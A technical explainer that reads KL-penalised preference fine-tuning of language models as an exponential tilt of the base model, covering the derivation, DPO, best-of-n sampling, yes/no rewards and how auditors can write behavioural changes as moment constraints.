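# Reading preference fine-tuning as a minimum relative entropy adjustment of a base model

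## What is compared: the base model, the tuned model and the divergence between them

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers start from a *base model* that already writes fluent text, collect judgements about which of two responses is better, and adjust the model so that the preferred kind of response becomes more likely. The result is the *tuned model*. Most versions also penalize departures from the base model during this adjustment.

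Because of the penalty, the ideal result is the base model with the probability of each response multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with that response's reward. Among all models with the same average reward, it is the closest to the base. Statisticians call this a minimum relative entropy adjustment, which is the smallest change to a distribution that satisfies a stated requirement.

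### A distribution over whole responses

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write a response, it draws one token, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the end marker. If the model gives "No" a probability of 0.6 after some prompt, and then gives the end marker 0.5, the complete response "No" has probability 0.3. For any one prompt, these products add up to one over all possible responses. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) therefore treats the model as a single distribution over complete sequences. We write a(y|x) for the base model's probability of response y to prompt x, and q(y|x) for the tuned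 model's.

A response of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 6 in 10^61. Such small numbers are easier to handle as logarithms, which turn the product of the token probabilities into a sum. The *log ratio* of a response compares the two models on the same text. It is log q(y|x) minus log a(y|x), and it is positive where tuning made the response more likely. Even if the tuned model gives each of those 200 tokens a probability only 1 per cent higher, the log ratio is about 2 and the whole response is about seven times as likely as before. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual computation, in which the tuned model generates the text, both models score the tokens, and the difference between their summed log probabilities is the log ratio.

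### From pairwise choices to a reward

In the standard recipe, developers first train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. The raw material is pairs of responses with a note of which one an annotator preferred. To get from choices to numbers, developers generally assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)]))

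If two responses have equal rewards, annotators are equally likely to pick either. A lead of one unit implies that they pick the higher-reward response 73 per cent of the time, and a lead of two units 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. The formula depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so a single reward has no meaning alone, and adding five points to every response to that prompt changes nothing.

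The judgements are noisy. Korbak and colleagues cite two influential projects in which annotators agreed with one another on 68 and 72 per cent of comparisons. They also stress that a reward model is a proxy with a limited ability to fit the feedback it is trained on. A tuned model can therefore match its reward closely and still disappoint the people whose preferences the reward was meant to capture.

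The second step is to adjust the language model itself. The objective is to maximise

E_q[r(x,y)] − β KL(q||a)

averaged over a collection of prompts. The first term is the average reward of the tuned model's responses. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the tuned model and the base, multiplied by a coefficient β, the *KL penalty*, which sets how much reward one unit of divergence costs. Its inverse, λ = 1/β, is the *tilt strength*: the cheaper the divergence, the harder the reward pulls on the base distribution. Some papers write β for this inverse, and their formulas need converting.

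Without the second term, a model maximises average reward by producing the single best-scoring response every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it happens even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. In practice, the symptoms of excessive optimisation are cruder, and Lambert's examples include repeated text, switches of language and strings of special characters. According to Lambert, most implementations in 2026 use a KL penalty to limit this.

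Three methods recur in the literature:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples responses from the current model, scores them, and updates the model in deliberately small steps.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains on the pairs themselves, raising the log ratio of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one.
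- Best-of-n leaves the base model as it is, draws n responses from it and returns the one with the highest reward.

PPO has its own step-wise KL term, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out. That term limits each update during training and is separate from the penalty for diverging from the base model.

### The divergence, with two outcomes

KL divergence, or relative entropy, is the average log ratio over responses that the tuned model produces:

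KL(q||a) = Σ q(y|x) log [q(y|x) / a(y|x)]

With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, "yes" and "no", and the base model says "yes" half the time. Tuning raises that rate to 0.9. The divergence of the tuned model from the base model is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or 0.368 nats. Swapping the two models gives 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or 0.511 nats. The order matters, which is one reason the term "KL distance", common in conversation, is imprecise.

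| Rate of "yes": base → tuned | Tuned model first, as in the objective (nats) | Base model first (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 → 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 → 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.511 |
| 0.5 → 0.99 | 0.637 | 1.614 |
| 0.5 → 1 | 0.693 | infinite |
| 0.001 → 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.007 |

The direction of the divergence hardly matters for modest shifts, but it matters a great deal for large ones. As the tuned model's probability of giving a response falls to zero, the divergence in the first column stays finite, while the divergence in the second grows without limit. In the last row, a tenfold increase in a rare behaviour produces a smaller divergence than a move from 50 to 60 per cent in a common one, so a small total divergence does not guarantee that rare behaviours stayed at the same rate.

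The example also shows how β works. If "yes" gets a reward of 1 and "no" gets 0, raising the rate of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.4 to the average reward and incurs a divergence penalty of 0.368β. The gain exceeds the penalty only if β is below about 1.09.

Tallman and West (2022), in *On Entropic Tilting and Predictive Conditioning*, interpret the divergence as the average evidence, in log odds, that one observation provides about which of the two distributions produced it. At 0.368 nats, a single answer provides very little evidence. Ten independent answers provide 3.68 nats on average, which corresponds to odds of about 40 to 1 in favour of the tuned model.

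Published figures may measure the divergence in different directions, so the direction should be checked before comparing them. Lambert reports work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which divergence from the base model closely tracked the loss of earlier skills, with an R² of 0.96. They put the base model first, which reverses the order in the training objective.

### Features, moments and support

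A divergence measures how much a model has changed but not what has changed. Describing what has changed requires *features*. A feature is any number computed from a prompt and a response, such as the word count, a flag that equals 1 if the response is a refusal and 0 otherwise, or a toxicity score from a classifier. The reward is also a feature. The average of a feature under a model is called a *moment*, and the moment of a yes/no flag is a rate. Moments are easy to estimate from samples, but they discard detail. For example, a model that always writes 200 words has the same average length as one that alternates between 50 and 350.

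The *support* of a model is the set of responses to which it gives non-zero probability. If the tuned model gives any probability to a response outside the base model's support, KL(q||a) is infinite, and no finite reward can offset it. Language models normally give every token some probability, however small, so the formal support covers every string up to the length limit. However, decoding settings that discard unlikely tokens create real zeros, and a probability of one in 10^61 is zero for most practical purposes.

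### Which base model?

Here, "base model" means the model from which the KL penalty measures divergence. The term often refers to the raw pretrained model, but in current practice the two are usually different. Between pretraining and preference tuning, developers normally carry out supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example responses to instructions. Lambert notes that the reference for the penalty is most often this instruction-tuned model, and sometimes a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning.

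The choice of base model determines what a comparison can show. Suppose the raw model refuses 1 per cent of a set of requests, the supervised model 20 per cent and the final model 30 per cent. If we count only whether each response is a refusal, the final model's divergence is 0.028 nats from the supervised model and 0.778 nats from the raw one. An auditor with the first figure would conclude that preference tuning made the model slightly more cautious. The second figure suggests a much larger change, most of which happened before any reward was used. The auditor can't get one figure from the other by subtraction, because the divergence of the supervised model from the raw one is 0.429 nats, and adding 0.028 to that gives only 0.457, well short of 0.778.

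Another reason to use the model from the penalty is that the description of the tuned model as a reweighted base follows from the objective above and holds for the particular a in it. Supervised fine-tuning has a different objective. As Lambert shows, it minimises the divergence with the training data as the first argument and the model as the second, and it contains no reward. If a developer releases the pretrained and final models but not the supervised one between them, an outsider can measure the total shift but can't safely attribute all of it to the reward, because part of it came from imitation. However, a comparison that starts from the supervised model misses every habit the model acquired earlier, however objectionable.

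### Where the principle comes from

The idea of changing a distribution as little as possible is much older than language models. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced relative entropy in 1951 as a measure of how well observations discriminate between two hypotheses. Kullback later proposed that, given new facts, one should adopt the distribution that fits them and is hardest to tell apart from the original. Toda (2011) identifies this as the first appearance of the minimum relative entropy principle, under the name "minimum discrimination information".

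Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, argued that someone who knows only certain averages should choose the distribution with the greatest entropy consistent with them, since it is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". Maximizing entropy is the special case of minimizing relative entropy in which the starting distribution is uniform. This case is useless for text because a uniform distribution over strings of tokens produces gibberish, whereas the base model contains everything worth preserving.

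*I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems* (Csiszar, 1975) treats the search for the closest permitted distribution as a projection, called the *I-projection*, in which KL divergence plays the role of squared distance. If the permitted distributions form a convex set, there is at most one I-projection, and an analogue of Pythagoras' theorem holds in the most important cases.

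Economic forecasters then put it to practical use. Robertson, Tallman and Whiteman (2002), in *Forecasting Using Relative Entropy*, drew 10,000 simulated futures from a statistical model of the economy and reweighted them so that their averages matched information from outside the model. In one example, that information was the path of the US federal funds rate implied by futures prices. Krueger, Clark and Ravazzolo (2014), in *Using Entropic Tilting to Combine BVAR Forecasts with External Nowcasts*, adjusted forecasts to match outside estimates of current economic conditions. The name "entropic tilting" comes from this literature. The analogy with language models is close because the simulated futures correspond to responses from the base model.

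The KL penalty was first used in language-model training as a practical remedy for degenerate text, and its connection with the older principle of minimum relative entropy became explicit later. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) started from the raw pretrained GPT-2 and expressed their requirements as moments. In one example, every text must be about sport and half of the texts must mention a female character. They then solved for the distribution closest to GPT-2 that met the requirements and trained a model to approximate it. Korbak and colleagues, starting from reinforcement learning, showed that maximising reward under a KL penalty amounts to approximating a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

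Neither group was the first to find the underlying formula. In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) traces it through control theory in the 2000s and judges that the fine-tuning literature largely rediscovered it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same equivalence to AI agents, replacing the single response with an entire sequence of states.

This reading appeals to auditors because it gives definite expectations about a pair of models. Suppose the average response is 40 per cent longer after tuning. The reward model may give higher scores to length itself, or it may give them to thoroughness, which made the responses longer. Training may also have changed the model in a way the reward doesn't explain. These three cases need different fixes, and the average length cannot distinguish them. To find out what changed between the base and the tuned model, and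 whether the reward explains it, the auditor has the two models, their log ratios on any text, and perhaps the reward model.

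## Deriving the distribution that KL-penalised training aims at

To judge whether a reward explains a tuned model, an auditor first needs to know what that reward would produce if training worked perfectly. For a prompt x, a reward r and a KL penalty β, the ideal result is

p(y|x) = a(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of a(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The distribution p is the *exponential tilt* of the base model by the reward. With λ = 1/β, the exponent is λ times the reward.

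### From the training objective to the tilt

The proof takes a few lines of algebra. Start with the divergence of an arbitrary model q from the tilt, and substitute the formula for p inside the logarithm:

KL(q||p) = KL(q||a) − E_q[r]/β + log Z

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

E_q[r] − β KL(q||a) = β log Z − β KL(q||p)

The left side is the training objective. On the right, β log Z depends on the base model, the reward and β, but not on q, so the objective rises only when KL(q||p) falls. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. This follows from the inequality log t ≤ t − 1, with t = p/q. The tilt is therefore the unique maximiser, and the maximum value is β log Z.

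Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the tilt multiplies the three probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Dividing by Z = 2.15 gives new probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34.

| Model | Average reward | KL from base (nats) | Penalised reward | KL from tilt (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
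| Tilt | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0 |
| B and C equally often | 1.50 | 1.06 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Always C | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 | 1.07 |

In every row, the last two columns add up to log Z, which is 0.77. Always giving the best response earns the most reward but scores worse than leaving the base model unchanged.

Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2022) prove the result in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*. They note that Ziegler and colleagues had mentioned the optimal distribution in 2019 without deriving it. Their theorem also covers the realistic case in which a neural network cannot represent the tilt exactly. Because the equation above holds for every q, the network with the highest penalised reward also has the smallest KL(q||p).

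The derivation requires Z to be finite. Z is always finite when the reward has an upper limit, but for some unbounded rewards Z is infinite and the tilted distribution does not exist.

Taking logarithms of the formula shows that the log ratio of the tilt to the base is λr − log Z, which is linear in the reward r. Each extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds against any other response by e^λ, and two responses with equal rewards keep their relative odds from the base model.

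### The difference identity and the Pythagorean relation

For a given base and reward, the tilts form a curve with one distribution for each value of λ, starting from the base model at λ = 0. Dymetman derives most of the theory of such families from an identity relating any two points on the curve. It also works with several features at once. Let φ be the list of features in the exponent, which may contain only the reward, and let λ be the matching list of multipliers. Take two tilts p₁ and p₂, with multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ and normalising constants Z₁ and Z₂. In their ratio, the base probability cancels:

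log(p₁/p₂) = (λ₁ − λ₂)·φ + log Z₂ − log Z₁

Now average both sides over the responses of any model q. The left side becomes a difference of two divergences:

KL(q||p₂) − KL(q||p₁) = (λ₁ − λ₂)·E_q[φ] + log Z₂ − log Z₁

This is the KL difference identity. It holds for any model q, including a network that training has moved far from the curve, provided the averages exist and at least one of the two divergences is finite. The right side depends on q only through its moments.

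The Pythagorean relation follows by using the identity twice. Let p be the tilt whose moments equal those of q, and let the base model take the place of p₂, so that λ₂ = 0 and Z₂ = 1. Then

KL(q||a) − KL(q||p) = λ·E_q[φ] − log Z

Putting p itself in the place of q gives

KL(p||a) = λ·E_p[φ] − log Z

Since p and q have the same moments, the right sides are equal, and therefore

KL(q||a) = KL(q||p) + KL(p||a)

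The divergence from the base of any model with the required moments is thus KL(p||a) plus a remainder, which is zero for the tilt and positive for every other model, so the tilt is the minimum relative entropy adjustment. This proof uses only the fact that a KL divergence cannot be negative, whereas textbook proofs usually rely on Lagrange multipliers.

In the three-response example, suppose a model answers A 47 per cent of the time, C 53 per cent, and never B. Its average reward is 1.06, the same as the tilt's. Its divergence from the base is 0.773 nats, of which 0.297 is the minimum for that average reward. The other 0.476 nats come from dropping B, which was not needed to reach that reward. An auditor who knew the base model and the reward function could calculate this split from the average reward and the total divergence alone.

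### Penalty, target or budget

Maximising reward under a divergence penalty and minimising divergence at a fixed average reward lead to the same family of distributions. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026), which proposes fine-tuning on features of whole responses, presents both problems and gives an exponential tilt as the solution to each. A third version maximises reward subject to a limit on the divergence. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) both pose the problem this way, though the latter writes β for the λ used here. The solution is again an exponential tilt, with λ just large enough for the divergence to reach the limit.

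The multiplier λ connects the three versions. For a bounded reward that is not constant, the tilt's average reward keeps rising as λ increases, at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the tilt. Each average between the lowest and highest possible rewards therefore corresponds to exactly one λ. If κ(m) is the smallest divergence at which a model can reach average reward m, the slope of κ at m is the corresponding λ. At the margin, λ is the number of extra nats of divergence needed per unit of extra reward, and β is the extra reward gained per extra nat.

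These relations explain a pattern that Korbak and colleagues listed as unexplained by their Bayesian account. Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that average reward grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence during training. If the reward of base responses is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, tilting raises the average reward by λσ² and produces a divergence of λ²σ²/2 nats, so a divergence of K nats corresponds to a gain of σ√(2K). Aouad and colleagues derive the same expression as an upper limit on the gain in true reward, in a model where true rewards are normally distributed. The calculation explains the shape of the curve under ideal tilting, but actual training need not follow the ideal path.

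Using a KL penalty differs from setting a target for average reward once there is more than one prompt. A single β gives every prompt the same multiplier λ and lets the average reward vary across prompts. If the developer requires a given average reward on each prompt, every prompt needs its own λ. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* chooses λ for each context in this way.

### Yes/no rewards and the meaning of β

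All of these quantities have simple formulas when the reward is 1 for responses that pass a test and 0 for the rest. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works them out for tests such as checking a mathematical answer. Let s be the base model's pass rate and m the tilt's. Then Z = 1 − s + s·e^λ, and

m/(1−m) = e^λ · s/(1−s)

The tilt multiplies the odds of passing by e^λ. The multiplier needed for a target m, and the divergence it costs, are

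λ = log[m/(1−m)] − log[s/(1−s)]

κ(m) = m log(m/s) + (1−m) log[(1−m)/(1−s)]

Suppose the base model passes 10 per cent of the time and the developer wants 90 per cent. The odds must go from 1:9 to 9:1, an 81-fold increase, so λ = log 81 = 4.39. The KL divergence from the base model is then 1.76 nats. Even at a pass rate of 100 per cent, the divergence would be only −log 0.1 = 2.30 nats, provided the model kept the base model's relative odds among passing responses. If the base model already passes half the time, the same target requires a ninefold increase in the odds, so λ = 2.20 and the divergence is 0.37 nats.

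| Base pass rate | λ needed for 90% | Corresponding β | Cost of 90% (nats) | Cost of 100% (nats) | Pass rate if λ = 2.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.79 | 0.15 | 3.82 | 4.61 | 8% |
| 10% | 4.39 | 0.23 | 1.76 | 2.30 | 50% |
| 50% | 2.20 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 90% |
| 90% | 0 | infinite | 0 | 0.11 | 99% |

The last column shows that the same β can produce a model that nearly always fails or one that nearly always passes, depending on the base rate. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues call β a hyperparameter "without a clear meaning", and Dymetman recommends stating the target pass rate instead. A developer can estimate the base rate from a batch of samples and then calculate β from the target. The reward scale matters too, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Without the base rate and the reward scale, a reader can therefore infer almost nothing from a published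 β about how far behaviour should have moved. Base rates also differ between prompts within a single training run, so one β can greatly change the answers to some prompts and barely affect the answers to others.

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues apply the formula to multiple-choice questions. If training gives a reward R for choosing the answer the user suggests, the optimum adds R/β to that answer's log-odds and leaves the ratios among the other answers' probabilities unchanged. They looked for this pattern in three small reasoning models by sampling 200 to 500 answers per question, with and without a line such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)". Adjusting only the suggested answer's log-odds removed 95 to 99 per cent of the average KL divergence between the answer distributions with and without that line.

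That result shows how much of a shift a single number can capture. However, it compares one tuned model's answers to two different prompts, whereas the formula compares two models on the same prompt. Guo and colleagues did not have the intermediate versions of the models needed to isolate the effect of training, and they present reward training only as a possible explanation.

### The filtered model

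As λ grows, the share of failing responses shrinks towards zero, while passing responses keep the relative odds that they had in the base model. The limit is the *filtered model*, which is the base model conditioned on passing the test. It gives each passing response the probability a(y|x)/s and every other response zero. For any model q that always passes,

KL(q||a) = KL(q||filtered) + log(1/s)

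so the filtered model is the closest to the base among all models that never fail.

Without a KL penalty, the filtered model is only one of many that maximise the reward. Dymetman points out that every model that always passes earns the same reward, including one that repeats a single passing response. Any penalty, however small, makes the maximiser unique, and as β falls towards zero, it approaches the filtered model. This is the ideal target, but actual training at small β often ends in mode collapse.

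The direction of the divergence matters. With a base rate of 0.1 and λ = 10, only about 0.04 per cent of the tilt's responses fail, and the divergence of the filtered model from the tilt is only 0.0004 nats. But the divergence of the tilt from the filtered model is infinite, because the tilt gives some probability to responses that have zero probability under the filtered model. The divergence of any ordinary language model from the filtered model is infinite for the same reason, so the standard objective cannot use the filtered model as its target directly. Sampling from the filtered model is easy by comparison. One draws from the base model until a response passes, which takes 1/s draws on average, or ten at this base rate.

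As tilting by a graded reward gets stronger, the target distribution approaches the base model conditioned on the highest reward that any response attains. If only one response has that reward, the limit puts all its probability on that response. The limit keeps the variety that makes the filtered model attractive only when many responses share the highest reward.

### Reading a reward off the log ratio

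The tilt formula also works in reverse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log[p(y|x)/a(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

In the three-response example, the log ratios are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, which are the rewards 0, 1 and 2 minus log Z.

The obstacle is Z(x), a sum over every possible response that no one can compute for a language model. But it is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula. The predicted probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ becomes

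1 / (1 + exp(−β[log ratio of y₁ − log ratio of y₂]))

DPO adjusts the language model until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices as well as possible. It uses the log ratio, multiplied by β, in place of the reward, and training requires no sampling from the model. With β = 0.1, a response's log ratio must exceed its rival's by ten nats for the formula to predict that annotators will choose it 73 per cent of the time. That difference corresponds to a 22,000-fold change in the relative odds of the two responses.

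Adding a constant to every reward for one prompt leaves the preferences unchanged and, as Rafailov and colleagues show, the ideal model too. An auditor can therefore use the log ratio to rank responses to one prompt and measure the differences in reward between them, but not to tell whether the responses to one prompt deserve more reward than those to another. These differences are in units of β, so an auditor who doesn't know β can recover them only up to scale.

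A more serious limitation is that the inversion works for any two models with the same support. Whatever happened in training, including a software bug or imitation of bad data, the tuned model is exactly the base model tilted by the log ratio of tuned to base probabilities. Finding such a reward is therefore no evidence that preference training produced the change. The tilt formula can be tested only when the reward or the features come from an independent source, such as the developer's reward model or a list of behaviours the auditor wrote down beforehand.

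Recovering the reward also requires the base model used in training. For DPO, this is sometimes a substitute that developers train on the preferred responses. With any other checkpoint, the recovered reward reflects both the preferences and the difference between that checkpoint and the actual base model.

### Best-of-n as reweighting by rank

Best-of-n involves no training, but it too reweights the base distribution. Assume that no two responses have the same reward, and let F be the share of base responses that score below a given response. For best-of-n to return that response, one of the n draws must produce it and the other n − 1 must all score lower. Best-of-n therefore multiplies its base probability by

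n · F^(n−1)

Best-of-n sampling with n = 4 makes the median response half as likely as under the base model, a response at the 90th percentile 2.9 times as likely, and the best response four times as likely. It depends only on how the rewards rank the responses, so squaring positive rewards leaves it unchanged but changes the tilt. For responses with distinct rewards, the divergence from the base is log n − (n−1)/n whatever the reward function, which is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 3.62 for n = 100.

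Since F^(n−1) equals exp((n−1) log F), best-of-n is an exponential tilt, with the logarithm of the percentile as the reward and n − 1 as the tilt strength. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that, when rewards are distinct, it matches the tilt by the original reward if and only if log F is a straight-line function of that reward. Few real rewards will meet this condition exactly, because it requires the share of responses scoring below r to grow exponentially with r until it reaches one at the maximum reward.

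With yes/no rewards, many responses tie, and best-of-n produces an exact tilt of the base model. It returns a random passing response if at least one of the n draws passes, and a random failing one otherwise, so the relative probabilities within each group don't change. With a base pass rate of 10 per cent, 22 draws give a 90 per cent pass rate, which corresponds to λ = 4.4 and a KL divergence of 1.76 nats from the base model. The formula for distinct rewards would give 2.14 nats, so an auditor who applied it here would overstate the shift.

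In other cases, best-of-n can still come close to a tilt. Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that the divergence per token between the two tends to zero as the text gets longer. They assume that each token depends on a limited stretch of context, that the reward is a sum of local contributions, and that n grows exponentially with length. Such growth soon becomes impractical. At a budget of 0.1 nats per token, a 200-token response would need about 490 million draws.

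Two variants of best-of-n aim at the tilt more directly:

- *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the fixed n with a random number from a Poisson distribution. Averaging over that number produces a weight close to an exponential of the percentile, and the resulting KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of that of the optimal tilt by percentile.
- *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a method that draws n responses and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λr). For bounded rewards, its average reward approaches that of the tilt with an error of order 1/n. When the base pass rate is 10 per cent and the target 90, the paper's bound guarantees an average reward within 10 per cent of the tilt's after 72 draws.

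The choice between best-of-n and tilting makes little difference for some purposes. Aouad and colleagues optimised small reward models with both methods, using 600 sampled responses for each of 1,000 prompts and a much larger reward model as the judge. The same scaling law fitted both sets of results. But the law describes average reward, and two methods can produce the same average while giving particular responses quite different probabilities.

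### The base as prior and the reward as evidence

The tilt formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then renormalises. Korbak and colleagues propose treating the base model as the prior, so that exp(r/β) is the probability of the evidence and the tilt is the posterior. This reading is exact if the reward is never positive, because exp(r/β) is then a valid probability. If a judge accepts each response with that probability, the tilt is the distribution of base model responses that the judge accepts. If the reward has a positive upper limit, subtracting that limit makes the reward non-positive without changing the tilt.

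On this reading, λ measures the strength of the evidence. In the yes/no example, λ = 4.39 means the evidence favours passing responses by 81 to 1. Training is then *variational inference*, a standard technique that searches a limited family of distributions for the one closest to a posterior.

Korbak and colleagues conclude from this that choosing the target distribution and approximating it are separate problems. A tuned model may behave badly because the reward captured the wrong preferences, or because training failed to approximate the target closely. They also argue that the KL penalty, rather than reward maximisation, explains why the method works, since methods that minimise divergence from a target without reinforcement learning perform comparably well.

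Calling the reward "evidence" can mislead, however, because a high reward is not necessarily evidence that an answer is true. Guo and colleagues give an example of a tilt with the right form but the wrong strength. They told two of their models how often the source of a hint was correct. On a four-option question, a source that is right 25 per cent of the time is no better than chance and should have no effect. Both models still moved towards the source's suggestion, even when its stated accuracy was zero. As the stated accuracy rose from 5 to 95 per cent, the log-odds shift should have increased by 5.89 under Bayes' rule, but it increased by only 1.46 in one model and 0.40 in the other.

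In online discussion of the Bayesian argument, a critic raised a different objection, that staying close to the base model is only a hack. The critic argued that developers who want varied responses should reward variety directly, and that in most applications the model should simply give the answer that looks best. On this view, the penalty is useful mainly because it keeps the model exploring and stops it from changing faster than the reward model can keep up. Rafailov and colleagues give a similar practical reason for the penalty, which is that the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data.

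Proponents of the Bayesian account replied that human text may already reflect much of what people value. In that case, the reward only has to correct the distribution of human text and be reliable on similar text. They also argued that no one should trust a learned reward completely, which is a reason to keep a prior. They conceded that the disagreement is partly philosophical, since someone who wants a decision-maker has less reason to preserve the base distribution than someone who wants a model of human knowledge and reasoning.

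Both sides accept the formula but disagree about whether the tilted distribution is a good target. As reward models improve, both views support a smaller β, but the critic could eventually let it go to zero, while on the Bayesian view the base model keeps some influence for as long as the reward is uncertain.

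## Writing behavioural changes as moment constraints

To find the minimum relative entropy adjustment, an auditor needs the base model, a list of features and a target for the average of each feature. Statements about behaviour, such as "the tuned model refuses more often", rarely come in this form. The auditor has to translate each statement into a number that anyone can compute from one prompt and one response, and set a target for the average of that number.

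### From a stated change to a feature and a target

| Stated change | Feature of one response | Target for its average |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses 30% of these requests | 1 if it refuses, otherwise 0 | 0.30 |
| Its responses average 200 words | Number of words | 200 |
| Half of its biographies are about women | 1 if the subject is a woman, otherwise 0 | 0.50 |
| At most 1% of responses have a toxicity score above 0.8 | 1 if the score exceeds 0.8, otherwise 0 | 0.01 or less |
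| Length has mean 200 and standard deviation 50 | Number of words; its square | 200; 42,500 |
| Median length is 150 words | 1 if it has 150 words or fewer, otherwise 0 | 0.50 |
| 80% of medical answers cite a source | 1[medical and cites] − 0.8 × 1[medical] | 0 |

In the last row, 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The third row assumes that every response is a biography. The toxicity row limits how often high scores occur, not the average score. A model with a low average can still produce a few extremely toxic responses.

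We can test whether a requirement could be a moment constraint by mixing two models that both meet it. In the mixed model, a fair coin flip before each response decides which of the two generates it. Every average under the mixed model lies halfway between the averages under the original two, so the mixed model must meet any moment constraint that they both meet. If it fails the requirement, the requirement is not a moment constraint.

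Variance fails this test. A model that always writes 100 words and one that always writes 300 both have zero variance in length, but the coin-flip model that picks between them has a variance of 10,000. We can instead fix two moments, the mean and the mean square. For a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 50, the mean square is 200² + 50² = 42,500. *FRESH* (Fuller, Bertolini and colleagues, 2026) adjusts simulated patients to match published trial results, and warns that the second moment fixes the variance only if the mean is fixed too. For example, a model that always writes about 206 words also has a mean square of 42,500, but its variance is zero.

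A quantile constraint can be written as a constraint on the share of responses at or below a fixed threshold. The threshold has to be a number, so "raise the median by a fifth" requires measuring the base model's median first. Tallman and West show that quantile constraints have an exact solution, which multiplies the probability of each response by the target share of its interval divided by the base share. If 70 per cent of base responses have at most 150 words and the target is 50 per cent, the factors are 0.71 up to 150 words and 1.67 above. The factor for a 151-word response is therefore 2.3 times the factor for a 150-word one, and a real training process is unlikely to produce such a jump. Fuller and colleagues replace the sharp step with a smooth curve.

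A conditional rate P(A|B) = c means that P(A and B) = c × P(B), so the average of 1[A and B] − c × 1[B] must be zero. Imposing this constraint can also change how often B occurs. Suppose 20 per cent of base responses are medical and half of those cite a source. Raising the citation rate among medical responses to 80 per cent requires λ = log 4 = 1.39. The tilt also reduces the medical share from 20 to 17 per cent, because giving fewer medical answers helps meet the constraint with the least relative entropy. A model that never gives medical answers would meet it trivially. An auditor who wants the medical share to stay the same must add it as a second constraint, unless the prompt alone determines whether an answer is medical, in which case the share cannot change.

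### Upper and lower bounds

Many requirements set a limit on an average rather than an exact target. The multiplier is negative or zero for an upper bound, and positive or zero for a lower bound. If the tilt for the other constraints already satisfies the bound, the bound's multiplier is zero. Otherwise the average equals the bound. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses this to add a safety limit to a reward. With one bound on expected cost, the problem reduces to finding one non-negative number, which the method multiplies by the cost and subtracts from the reward.

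When several averages have lower bounds above their base values, the bounds can be treated as exact targets only if none of the resulting multipliers is negative. Tallman and West omit this condition, although their own example with two normally distributed scores includes cases where a multiplier is negative. Suppose the scores have standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.8, and their averages must rise by at least 1 and at least 0.5, respectively. Tilting by the first score alone to raise its average by 1 also raises the second by 0.8, which meets both bounds with a relative entropy of 0.5 nats. Treating the bounds as exact targets would limit the second rise to 0.5, with a multiplier of −0.83, and increase the relative entropy to 0.625 nats.

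### Solving for the multipliers

No one can sum over every possible response, so the usual method works with a sample from the base model:

1. Draw responses from the base model and compute their features.
2. Choose trial multipliers and give each response a weight proportional to exp(λ·φ), scaled so that the weights add up to one.
3. Compute the weighted average of each feature.
4. Adjust the multipliers and repeat until the averages match the targets.

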